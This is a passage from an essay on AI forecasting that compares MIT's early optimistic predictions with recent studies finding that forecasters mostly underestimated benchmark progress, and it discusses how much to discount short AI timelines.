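Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and their recent record is very different from MIT's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists' predictions, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026.

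The worst miss was about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In 2025 he had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution stands. Minsky's optimistic 1967 textbook forecast has a slightly better score, 0.81, if he was 90 percent sure of it.

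Todd chose which forecasts to score and has argued publicly for short timelines, so other tallies are a useful check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40 percent against an actual 40.7) and clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable predictions about 2025 were mostly too optimistic, but noted that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect a lot.

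Over a longer period, forecasts have tended to be too cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021. Professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge in two successive rounds, and experts did worse than the forecasters. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's mid-January predictions for the year, about how long a software task AI could complete, already looked too low by early March.

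The nearest equivalent from MIT is the list of three-year milestones from June 1973, none of which the laboratory completed in full. In the 2020s, results have more often arrived earlier than forecast. This is good evidence that the two periods differ, though it concerns tests that a computer can grade. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

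In Todd's scoring, company leaders, the forecasters most like Minsky, were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18, which suggests multiplying their forecasts by up to three. The factor was about two for Minsky's textbook forecast, on a loose reading, and four for Simon and Newell's chess forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that some laboratory leaders expect human-level AI within one to four years. Tripling that gives three to 12 years, which is still soon, but the factor of three comes from forecasts a few months long and may not hold for longer ones.

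The premise about evidence matters most. Minsky extrapolated from programs that could solve algebra problems without knowing what an uncle was. Current forecasters start from machines that match the average adult on most mental tasks lasting up to a few hours, and they have years of measurements to extrapolate. But they can still repeat his mistake of assuming that only effort and machines are lacking. If a system that can hold an office job for a year requires an idea nobody has had, benchmark trends can't be used to predict when it will arrive. The MIT forecasts are a good reason to ask anyone with a short timeline whether they think the remaining problems need new ideas or only more effort and machines.
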